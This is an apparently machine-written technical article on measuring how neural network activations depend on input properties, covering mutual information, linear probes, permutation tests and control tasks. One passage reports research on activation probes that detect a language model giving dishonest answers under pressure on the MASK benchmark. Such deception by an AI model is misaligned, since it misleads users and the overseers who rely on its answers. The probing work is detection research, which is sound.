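# Measuring how strongly a neural network's activations depend on a property of its input

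## Activations, input properties and statistical dependence

A neural network turns an input into an output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations exactly for any input, but the numbers have no labels showing, for example, that the text is in French or that a statement in it is false. To find out whether activations vary with such a property, researchers record them for many inputs whose property they already know, then measure how strongly the activations and the property are related. These measurements help explain how language models represent grammar and facts. They also underlie monitors that use a model's activations to flag harmful requests while it runs.

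### Which numbers to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes one vector per token at every layer. The length of each vector, d, is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Before measuring anything, an analyst has to pick one of these vectors or combine several into one. The result is the activation vector, H.

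The measured dependence can vary with the layer and component the activations come from. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained small classifiers (probes) on 25 language models to predict two things about a word from its vector: its dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. On German text in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe got the dictionary form right 94% of the time a quarter of the way up the network and 65% of the time at the last layer. Its accuracy on inflection stayed between 93% and 95% across those layers. These vectors came from the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. When probes instead read the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, accuracy on dictionary forms in the middle layers fell from roughly 60–90% to 20–40%.

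Researchers also have to choose which token positions to measure. For a property of a single word, Li and Subramani use the word's last token. For a property of a whole prompt, researchers often use the prompt's last token. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) explain why in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so only the final vector can reflect the entire text. Pooling, which usually means averaging the vectors over all tokens, also covers the whole text. But if only one token in a hundred carries a trace of the property, averaging reduces that trace to a hundredth of its strength.

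### Properties and datasets

The property, Y, is a label on each input or each token. It can be binary (whether a request is harmful), categorical (which of nine languages a text is in) or continuous (the year of an event). Labels come from people or software, and random labelling errors weaken the measured dependence.

The joint distribution of H and Y depends on both the network, which maps inputs to vectors, and the distribution of labelled inputs, which the analyst chooses. If every harmful prompt in a sample is in English and every harmless one is in French, activations that respond only to language will depend perfectly on harmfulness. A sentence such as "layer 20 encodes harmfulness" is therefore shorthand for a claim about layer 20 and a particular collection of prompts.

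### Independence, correlation and mutual information

H and Y are independent if their joint distribution is the product of their marginal distributions, p(h, y) = p(h) p(y) for every h and y. With a binary label, this means that the activations have the same distribution under both labels. If the two distributions differ in any way, such as in mean or spread, H and Y are dependent.

Correlation measures only the linear part of statistical dependence. The correlation of two numbers A and B is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, ρ = cov(A, B) / (σ_A σ_B). Suppose that two coordinates of H are independent standard normal variables and that Y is +1 when their product is positive and −1 when it is negative. The two coordinates together determine Y completely, but each has zero correlation with Y, as does every weighted sum of them. A classifier that divides the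 plane with a single straight line is right at most 62.5% of the time, whereas one that multiplies the coordinates is always right.

Mutual information (MI) covers every kind of dependence. It rests on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. Information theorists usually write entropy as H; since H already stands for activations, the letter S takes its place:

S(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy S(Y|H) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once H is known. MI is the difference between the two, which also equals the average log-ratio of the joint distribution to the product of the separate ones:

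I(H; Y) = S(Y) − S(Y|H) = Σ_y ∫ p(h, y) ln ( p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y)) ) dh

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021) note in *Sliced Mutual Information* that this quantity is zero only when the variables are independent. In the product example, it is the full 0.693 nats.

For a categorical label S(Y|H) cannot fall below zero, so I(H; Y) can never exceed S(Y). The ceiling is ln 2 for a balanced binary label and ln 9, about 2.2 nats, for nine equally common languages. It moves with the dataset. If harmful prompts make up 1% of the sample instead of half, the ceiling drops from 0.693 to 0.056 nats with no change to the network, which makes raw MI values from differently balanced datasets a poor basis for comparison. Continuous properties have no such ceiling: if H determines Y exactly, the MI can be infinite. (The MI between activations and the whole input, as opposed to a label, runs into the same trouble.)

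### A running example

Let Y take two values with equal probability, and let H have d = 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The label shifts the mean of H by δ standard deviations along one direction u, a vector of length 1, so that the mean is +(δ/2)u under one label and −(δ/2)u under the other. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the first label as

ln ( P(Y = 1 | h) / P(Y = 0 | h) ) = δ (u·h)

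where u·h is the weighted sum of the activations with the entries of u as weights. Nothing else about h matters. The best possible guess goes by the sign of u·h, and it is right with probability Φ(δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For δ = 4 that is Φ(2) = 97.7%.

To calculate the MI, let L be the log-odds in favour of the true label. Across draws, L is normally distributed with mean δ²/2 and variance δ², and S(Y|H) is the average of ln(1 + e^(−L)). At δ = 4 this average is 0.060 nats, so I(H; Y) = 0.693 − 0.060, or about 0.63 nats. At δ = 2 the MI is almost halved, to 0.34 nats, although the best accuracy is still 84.1%.

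This dependence is hard to detect in a single coordinate. If u spreads evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each mean shifts by only 4/64 of a standard deviation, and the best guess of the label from any one coordinate is right 51.2% of the time. The projection onto u, however, has a correlation of 0.89 with the label coded as ±1. The formula that converts correlation to mutual information for jointly normal variables, I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²), does not apply here because the label is not normally distributed. It would give 0.80 nats, which is impossible because it exceeds the label's entropy.

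### What processing can do to information

Rotating the activations in the example, rescaling them and cubing every coordinate leaves the MI at 0.63 nats. Invertible maps don't change MI, because the original vector can be recovered from the transformed one.

By the data-processing inequality, I(f(H); Y) ≤ I(H; Y) for every function f, so transforming the activations H cannot add information about Y. It may lose information if f is not invertible. Projecting H onto u discards 4,095 dimensions but loses no information about Y, because the log-odds depend only on u·h. Keeping only the sign of u·h reduces the information from 0.63 nats to about 0.58. The inequality also applies to pooling over tokens.

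The inequality also applies across a network's layers when all token positions are taken together. The vectors at layer 20 cannot jointly contain more information about Y than the vectors at layer 19 from which the network computed them. The vector at a single position can contain more than it did one layer earlier, because attention brings in information from other tokens. A rise in dependence at the last token from one layer to the next is therefore consistent with the inequality, and may only mean that information has moved there from other positions.

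### Effective dimension

In the running example, the noise has equal variance in all 4,096 directions. Real activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and there are several ways to measure this unevenness. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Subramani needed 240 of these directions to account for half the variance and 2,051 to account for 90%. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, which has the same width, one was enough to account for 90%.

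Activations can still carry information about the input after such a collapse. Li and Subramani found that the collapse coincides with a few coordinates of very large magnitude, up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a peak of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One component also accounts for 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a linear probe halfway up that model identified the inflection of German words with 93% accuracy.

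The participation ratio sums up the whole spectrum in one number. With λ_i the variance along the i-th component,

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

which equals d when all directions vary equally and 1 when only one varies at all. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models of width 768 and found a ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers, rising to seventy or more at the last.

These figures depend on the number of inputs used. A centred sample of n vectors spans at most n − 1 directions, and the usual estimate of the participation ratio is too low even when n is large enough for this limit not to matter. In the running example, the true value is about 4,080, but the usual estimate from 1,000 samples would be about 800. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to terms in the sums that count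 the same sample twice, and remove it by averaging only over distinct samples. They tested the correction on the last-token vectors of a Llama 3 model of width 4,096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 48 sentences per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low, while the corrected one barely changed with sample size.

Another family of estimators uses distances between neighbouring points to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the data lie. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of only about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in a network whose layers stretch distances by a bounded factor, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of the language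 models they tested. A constant bias could not produce that rise. The estimates closely track how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions, so it is probably safer to read them as a measure of that spread than as the true intrinsic dimension.

The choice of dataset also affects estimates of dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, also of width 4,096, using 10,000 samples of each. The estimated dimension was higher for nouns at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43, so a typical noun occurred about four times and a typical preposition more than 200 times. The estimator used the 128 nearest neighbours of each sample. For a typical noun, these had to include other nouns,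 while for a typical preposition they could all be the same word in other contexts. When each class contained 25 words with 400 occurrences of each, the order reversed.

For measuring dependence, the effective dimension of H matters less than the number of directions in which H and Y are related. These numbers can differ greatly. In the running example, the variance of H fills about 4,080 dimensions, but H and Y are related in only one direction. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that the number of related directions, rather than the width, can determine how many samples an MI estimate needs, provided that such low-dimensional structure exists.

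### Three questions about a measured dependence

The activations H contain information about the input property Y, in whatever form, if the mutual information (MI) between them, I(H; Y), is above zero for the dataset at hand.

MI does not measure how easily a simple readout can extract the label. The product example holds more information about its label than the running example does (0.693 nats against 0.63), but a linear readout reaches only 62.5% accuracy on the product example, compared with 97.7% on the running example. Goldfeld and Greenewald point out that deep classifiers produce representations from which the label is easier and easier to infer, although by the data-processing inequality these contain no more information about the label than the input did.

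Measuring the dependence between H and Y cannot show whether the network uses the information about Y in H, however many samples are used, because the formula does not include the network's output. For example, if the weights of the next layer cancelled the direction u exactly, the shift along u would not affect the output, but I(H; Y) would still be 0.63 nats. Determining whether the network uses the information requires evidence about what happens downstream, for instance from changing the activations and observing what the network then does.

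## Training a probe to predict the property

Researchers most often measure this dependence by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property Y from the activations H while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe's predictions on new inputs are better than chance by a statistically significant margin, H and Y are dependent. How well the probe predicts Y also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between H and Y.

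Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the output of each layer of an image classifier. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the way. Because later layers cannot add information about the class, the falling error means the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use.

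### The procedure

The analyst runs every labelled input through the network, records the activation vectors at one layer and reduces them to one vector per input, usually the last token's vector or the average over tokens. The analyst then splits the labelled vectors into a training set for fitting the probe's weights, a validation set for making choices such as the layer, and a test set for computing the final score. Near-duplicate inputs, such as two versions of one sentence, belong in the same set. Many analysts also standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) computes the means and standard deviations on the training set and reuses them on the other two, which keeps the test inputs from influencing the probe.

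*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure to detect four concepts, including ambition, in passages of one to three sentences. The ambition dataset has 11,854 passages, half of which contain the concept, split 70/10/20. A linear probe on the last-token vectors of Llama-3-8B reached 91% test accuracy at layer 15. Averaging the vectors over tokens gave higher accuracy at most layers, and 87% even at the embedding layer. Each vector there depends only on its own token, so much of the ambition in these passages must be detectable from word choice alone.

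Averaging worked less well on longer texts. The team also ran the probes along 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. The score from last-token vectors rose and fell with the concept, but the score from a running average did not.

### Probe architectures

The simplest probe takes the difference between two averages:

w = μ₊ − μ₋,  score(h) = w·h

The difference-of-means probe uses the direction w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activation vectors of the training inputs with and without the property. It needs no optimisation, but it does not account for correlations between coordinates. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for them by using w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has 8.4 million distinct entries, and its sample estimate has no inverse when there are fewer inputs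 than dimensions.

Logistic regression also scores an input by a weighted sum, z = w·h + b, and converts the score to a probability, P(Y = 1 | h) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i [ ln(1 + e^(z_i)) − y_i z_i ] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where y_i is 1 or 0. The first term is the average cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The second, an L2 penalty, discourages large weights. The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In the running example, where the log-odds equal δ(u·h), the weights w = δu give exactly the right probabilities, and the difference of means is also δu.

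On the product example, logistic regression fails completely. Flipping the signs of both coordinates leaves the label unchanged, so w and −w fit equally well and the best compromise is w = 0, a probability of one half for every input. A probe with one hidden layer can solve it:

z = v·ReLU(Ah + a) + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each row of A defines one hidden unit. Four units are enough to compute the sign of h₁h₂, because |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| has the same sign and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But a probe with 100 hidden units at width 4,096 has about 410,000 weights and biases, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression. Its result also depends on the random starting weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training from many random starts and keeping the best probe on validation data also improved test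 results.

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. With x_j the activation vector at token j,

score = Σ_j a_j (v·x_j),  a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)

Training fits both q, which sets each token's weight, and v, which scores its content. If q is zero, all tokens count equally and the formula reduces to a linear probe on the average vector. If instead one token in a hundred contains information about the property, and q·x is higher by 5 there than at the others, that token gets 60% of the weight instead of 1%. Kramár and colleagues pass every token's vector through a small neural network, then sum several such terms, each with its own q and v.

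### From test loss to mutual information

A probe's test loss gives a lower bound on I(H; Y). Let q(y|h) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y, and p(y|h) the true one. Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits the expected cross-entropy in two:

−E[ln q(Y|H)] = −E[ln p(Y|H)] + E[ln ( p(Y|H) / q(Y|H) )]

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy S(Y|H). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least S(Y|H), and

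I(H; Y) = S(Y) − S(Y|H) ≥ S(Y) − (expected cross-entropy)

For a balanced binary label, S(Y) is 0.693 nats. If the average loss on test data is 0.20 nats, the activations contain at least 0.693 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats of information about the label. In the running example, the ideal probe has a loss of 0.060 nats, so the bound equals the true value, 0.63 nats. A probe with a loss of 0.20 nats on the same data would give a bound 0.14 nats too low, entirely because its predictions are worse than the ideal probe's.

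The average loss over a finite test set only estimates the expected loss. If the losses on 1,000 test inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the standard error of their average is 0.016 nats, and using a one-sided 95% confidence limit lowers the bound from 0.49 to 0.47 nats. An overconfident probe can have a test loss above 0.693 nats, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative, since mutual information is never below zero.

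*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this bound and concludes that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. Researchers use control tasks to study the separate question of whether such a probe has learned the task by itself. The paper also points out that the difference between two such estimates is not a bound. If layer 10 gives a loss of 0.25 nats and layer 20 a loss of 0.20, the bounds are 0.44 and 0.49 nats, but layer 10 may still contain more information than layer 20, in a form that the probe extracts badly.

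Accuracy is less informative than the loss because it ignores how confident the probe is in each prediction. Suppose a property has two equally common labels. One set of activations lets a probe predict every label with 80% confidence, while another determines the label for 60% of inputs and gives no information about the rest. The best accuracy is 80% in both cases, but the mutual information is 0.19 nats in the first and 0.42 nats in the second. Accuracy is also misleading for rare properties. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a probe that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

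AUC avoids that problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUC depends only on the ranking of scores, and it can miss a dependence. If the scores are normally distributed under both labels, with the same mean but three times the standard deviation under one, the AUC is exactly 0.5 even though the scores depend on the label.

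### What a linear probe can fit by chance

The bound fails if the analyst computes it on the training set, and in high dimension it fails badly. A theorem in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, better known from his 1965 paper on the same subject, counts how many ways of labelling n points a linear classifier can reproduce without error. For a classifier with m adjustable weights, the number is

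C(n, m) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} (n−1 choose k)

out of 2ⁿ possible labellings. With a bias term, m = d + 1. The points must be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points of a plane on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first n points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one adjustable weight, so C(n, m−1) labellings have this property, and

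C(n+1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m−1)

Repeating the step gives the sum. For four points in a plane and a line with a bias, n = 4 and m = 3, so the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings put diagonally opposite corners in the same class, as in the product example.

Dividing C(n, m) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is 1 for n up to m and, by symmetry, exactly one half at n = 2m. A linear probe with a bias term on activations of width 4,096 can therefore reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 points, and a random labelling of 8,194 points half the time. The probability falls from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to about 1.2% at 8,400.

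Suppose an analyst labels 2,000 prompts by tossing a coin. Some linear probe will classify all of them correctly, and scaling up its weights brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Measured on the training data, the activations would then appear to carry 0.693 nats of information about the labels, when they actually carry none. On new prompts, the probe is right half the time.

Abdelwahab and colleagues' training set for ambition was almost exactly at this limit, with about 8,300 passages. By the theorem, a random labelling of that many passages has roughly a 13% chance of being separable. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy on the unshuffled test set dropped to around 50% at every layer.

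Cover counted the labellings a probe can fit, but this count has little bearing on how well the probe will predict a label that really depends on the activations. His report does not consider whether the points cluster by category. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, note that two well-separated clusters are linearly separable no matter how many points they contain. With real labels and fewer points than weights, many hyperplanes separate the training data equally well, and the analyst needs a reason to prefer one of them.

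Regularisation favours small weights. Its effect is easiest to see in ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty of strength α. Let s_i² be the sum of squares of the training activations along their i-th principal component. The penalty multiplies the fitted weight along that component by s_i²/(s_i² + α), so it barely changes the weights along directions in which the activations vary widely and shrinks the weights nearly to zero along those in which they hardly vary. The sum of these factors is the probe's effective number of parameters, which can be far below d, the number of activation dimensions.

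*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used strongly regularised ridge probes (α = 200) to classify whether sentences from company reports and news articles concerned environmental matters. Each probe was fitted on at most 1,600 sentences, well under the 4,097 for which a linear probe on Qwen-3-8B's activations can separate any labelling. Accuracy on held-out sentences was still 95.1%. This figure is probably slightly high, because it is the best result among four models and the team compared prompt wordings on the same sentences.

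### Permutation tests

A probe that scores 56% on 200 test inputs may have found a weak dependence or may have been lucky. A permutation test shows how often luck alone would do as well:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and compute a score on held-out data, such as accuracy or the bound in nats.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs and leave the activations as they are. This destroys any dependence between H and Y but preserves the number of inputs with each label.
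3. Repeat the whole procedure on the shuffled labels, including any choice of penalty or layer, and record the new score.
4. Do this R times and count the r shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

The p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1), as in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), where R is the number of times the labels are shuffled and r is the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels. With R = 1,000 and r = 12, it is 0.013. The smallest possible value is 1/(R + 1), or 0.00498 for 200 shuffles. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports this value for all five of its representations, which means only that none of its 200 shuffles did as well as the real labels.

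If the inputs come in related groups, labels may be interchangeable only within each group, in which case they have to be shuffled within groups. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) permutes labels separately for each scenario in its dataset and refits the classifier 1,000 times. Where the analysis includes a search for the best penalty, it repeats the search for every permutation, because tuning the penalty on the real labels and reusing it for the shuffled ones would give the real labels an unfair advantage.

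Refitting a large probe thousands of times takes a lot of compute, but ridge regression does not require it. Its held-out predictions equal a matrix times the vector of labels, and the matrix depends only on the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) computes the matrix once per layer and data split, after which each shuffle of the labels takes one multiplication. The paper estimates that 24 layers, 1,000 shuffles and two sets of 1,000 texts would take a few seconds on a laptop. This method does not work for logistic regression, because its predictions are not linear in the labels.

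A small p-value is evidence that the activations depend on the property, but the dependence may be weak. With 10,000 balanced test inputs, an accuracy of 51% is about two standard errors above chance. A large p-value may only mean that the probe is the wrong kind. Logistic regression would not detect the dependence in the product example at any sample size, even though H determines Y completely.

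### Choosing among layers

Analysts usually probe many layers and report the best one, which inflates the result if they choose the layer using the test set. Suppose 32 layers contain no information about a balanced binary label, and the test set has 200 inputs. Each layer's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points around 50%. If the layers were independent, the best would score about 57% on average, and there would be an 81% chance that at least one reached p < 0.05. Neighbouring layers are highly correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller.

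Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the probe's score by an amount that varies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing among 12 layers this way raised average accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes networks trained on brain recordings, found a mean inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the network's output when the layer was chosen on test data, but did worse than the output when it was chosen on validation data.

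The simplest remedy is to choose the layer without the test set and then test only that layer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a difference-of-means probe, which takes little enough compute to cross-validate at all 32 layers of a model using only the training data. When data are scarce, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. An inner loop chooses the layer within each training portion, and an outer loop scores that choice on the data left out. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) ran 50 such outer splits on 444 programming tasks. The inner loop chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8, so the data support a range of layers better than any single one. Hazenoot and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by training a probe at nearly every layer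 and combining the scores with a logistic regression.

To test all the layers at once, the analyst can apply each shuffle to every layer and record only the highest score. Comparing the highest score on the real labels with these scores corrects for the number of layers and accounts for the correlation between them. The cruder Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 32 layers, it lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles to reach. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the layers reported as significant.

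Scanning the layers can still be worthwhile. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base was never the best for detecting social bias in mixed text, and that using the best layer instead improved AUC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The smallest of these gains could come from layer selection alone, which can inflate AUC by that much.

Detecting a difference between two similar layers can require a large dataset. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating the required size from a small pilot study. As a rough guide, if two probes' losses differ by 0.02 nats on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across inputs, detecting the average difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 1,770 test inputs.

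### Training on very few positive examples

Some properties are so rare that labelled examples are hard to find. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested how well probes work when only 1 to 150 training inputs have the property. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the MASK benchmark, in which the model first answers under neutral prompts and is then pressured to answer otherwise. For each number of positive examples, they trained some probes with an equal number of negatives and others with a large fixed number of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

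They compared 13 probes. One was an attention probe, and the other 12 combined four ways of pooling tokens with three kinds of score. The scores were logistic regression on the activations, logistic regression on 1,024 features from a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that represents activations as a long list of features, most of them zero), and the difference in cosine similarity to the two class means. They kept the penalties at fixed defaults because an analyst with three positive examples cannot spare any for validation.

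The table gives the average effect of adding the extra negatives for the five probes with the highest AUC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. The text-message rows come from the spam probes trained on email.

| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
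| MASK answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negative examples clearly helped when positives were scarcest, but the benefit did not carry over reliably from emails to text messages. Doubling the positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o-mini improved AUC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling them with real spam. Expanding the positive set ten- or twentyfold this way made results worse, probably because the probes began to fit the style of the generated text.

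These results seem hard to square with Cover's theorem. Gemma-2-9b has a width of 3,584, so a linear probe could fit any labelling of the 1,751 to 1,900 emails in the larger training sets. The running example shows how a probe can succeed anyway. If a difference-of-means probe has n₊ positive and n₋ negative training inputs, sampling error adds noise of variance 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ to every coordinate of w. With the threshold at its correct value, accuracy on new inputs is about

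Φ( (δ/2) · δ / √(δ² + d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)) )

For δ = 4 and d = 4,096, the probe's accuracy is 61% with ten training inputs of each kind, 79% with a hundred and 95% with a thousand. But if the activations vary in just 20 directions, including u, 20 replaces 4,096 in the formula, and the accuracy with ten inputs of each kind is 96%.

Trained probes can exploit such low-dimensional structure through regularisation. As the L2 penalty in logistic regression grows, the direction of w approaches the difference of the class means, which needs no more data than the formula implies. There is also direct evidence that a few directions carry much of the signal for some properties. Abdelwahab and colleagues projected activations from layer 15 of Llama-3-8B onto principal components computed from separate text. Accuracy on ambition was 74% with 20 components and 80% with 80 components, compared with 91% for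 the full vector. At the last layer, 80 components gave 88%, compared with 92% for the full vector. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), cross-validation consistently selected five to eight directions for predicting whether a model's answer was correct.

The formula may also explain why extra negatives stop helping. With three positives and 20 noisy directions, increasing the negatives from three to 1,750 raises the predicted accuracy from about 93% to 95%. With 150 positives, the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If all 4,096 directions were equally noisy, the gain at 150 positives would be about five points. The spam results look more like the 20-direction case, although spam is an easy concept for a large model and the experiments used only one layer of each model.

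Tyagi and Heimersheim could measure these effects because they had plenty of labelled positive examples to test on. An analyst who has only a handful must use some of them to check the probe, and learns little from the check. If a probe detects eight of ten held-out positives, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 44% to 97%.

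## Separating what the network encodes from what the probe learns

A high probe score shows that the activations depend on the property, but the probe may have learned much of the relation between the two itself. Suppose each word's vector identifies the word and contains no other information. A probe with enough weights can learn from its training set that *banana* is a noun and *eat* is a verb. It will then tag both words correctly in new sentences, even though the network has not grouped words by part of speech. Testing on held-out data does not reveal this, because the same words recur there. A permutation test does not reveal it either. Shuffling the tags among the tokens breaks the link between words and tags, so accuracy falls to chance no matter how much the probe had memorised from the real labels.

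Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the network's contribution from the probe's, and some argue that the separation makes no sense.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it on a second, artificial task with the same inputs. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

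1. For each distinct word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe with the same architecture and settings on these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

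The network cannot have learned the arbitrary tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. At best, it will correctly tag every held-out token whose word occurred in training and perform at chance on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings, using 39,832 training sentences. These are the results for the first layer:

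| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on the arbitrary ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of this capacity to memorise and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

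Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, but its selectivity was 26.0 points on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer because it is closer to the embeddings, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. But control accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second with no change in the probe's architecture, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a prompt-based probe, whose accuracy on the control task was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

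The real task and its control can also differ in difficulty. Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. For the control, they randomly assigned each distinct word a rule that attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7 points. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 points but was right only 89.0% of the time on the real task. The first probe's selectivity was negative because the arbitrary rules were slightly easier to learn than English grammar, so it is not evidence that ELMo lacks syntax.

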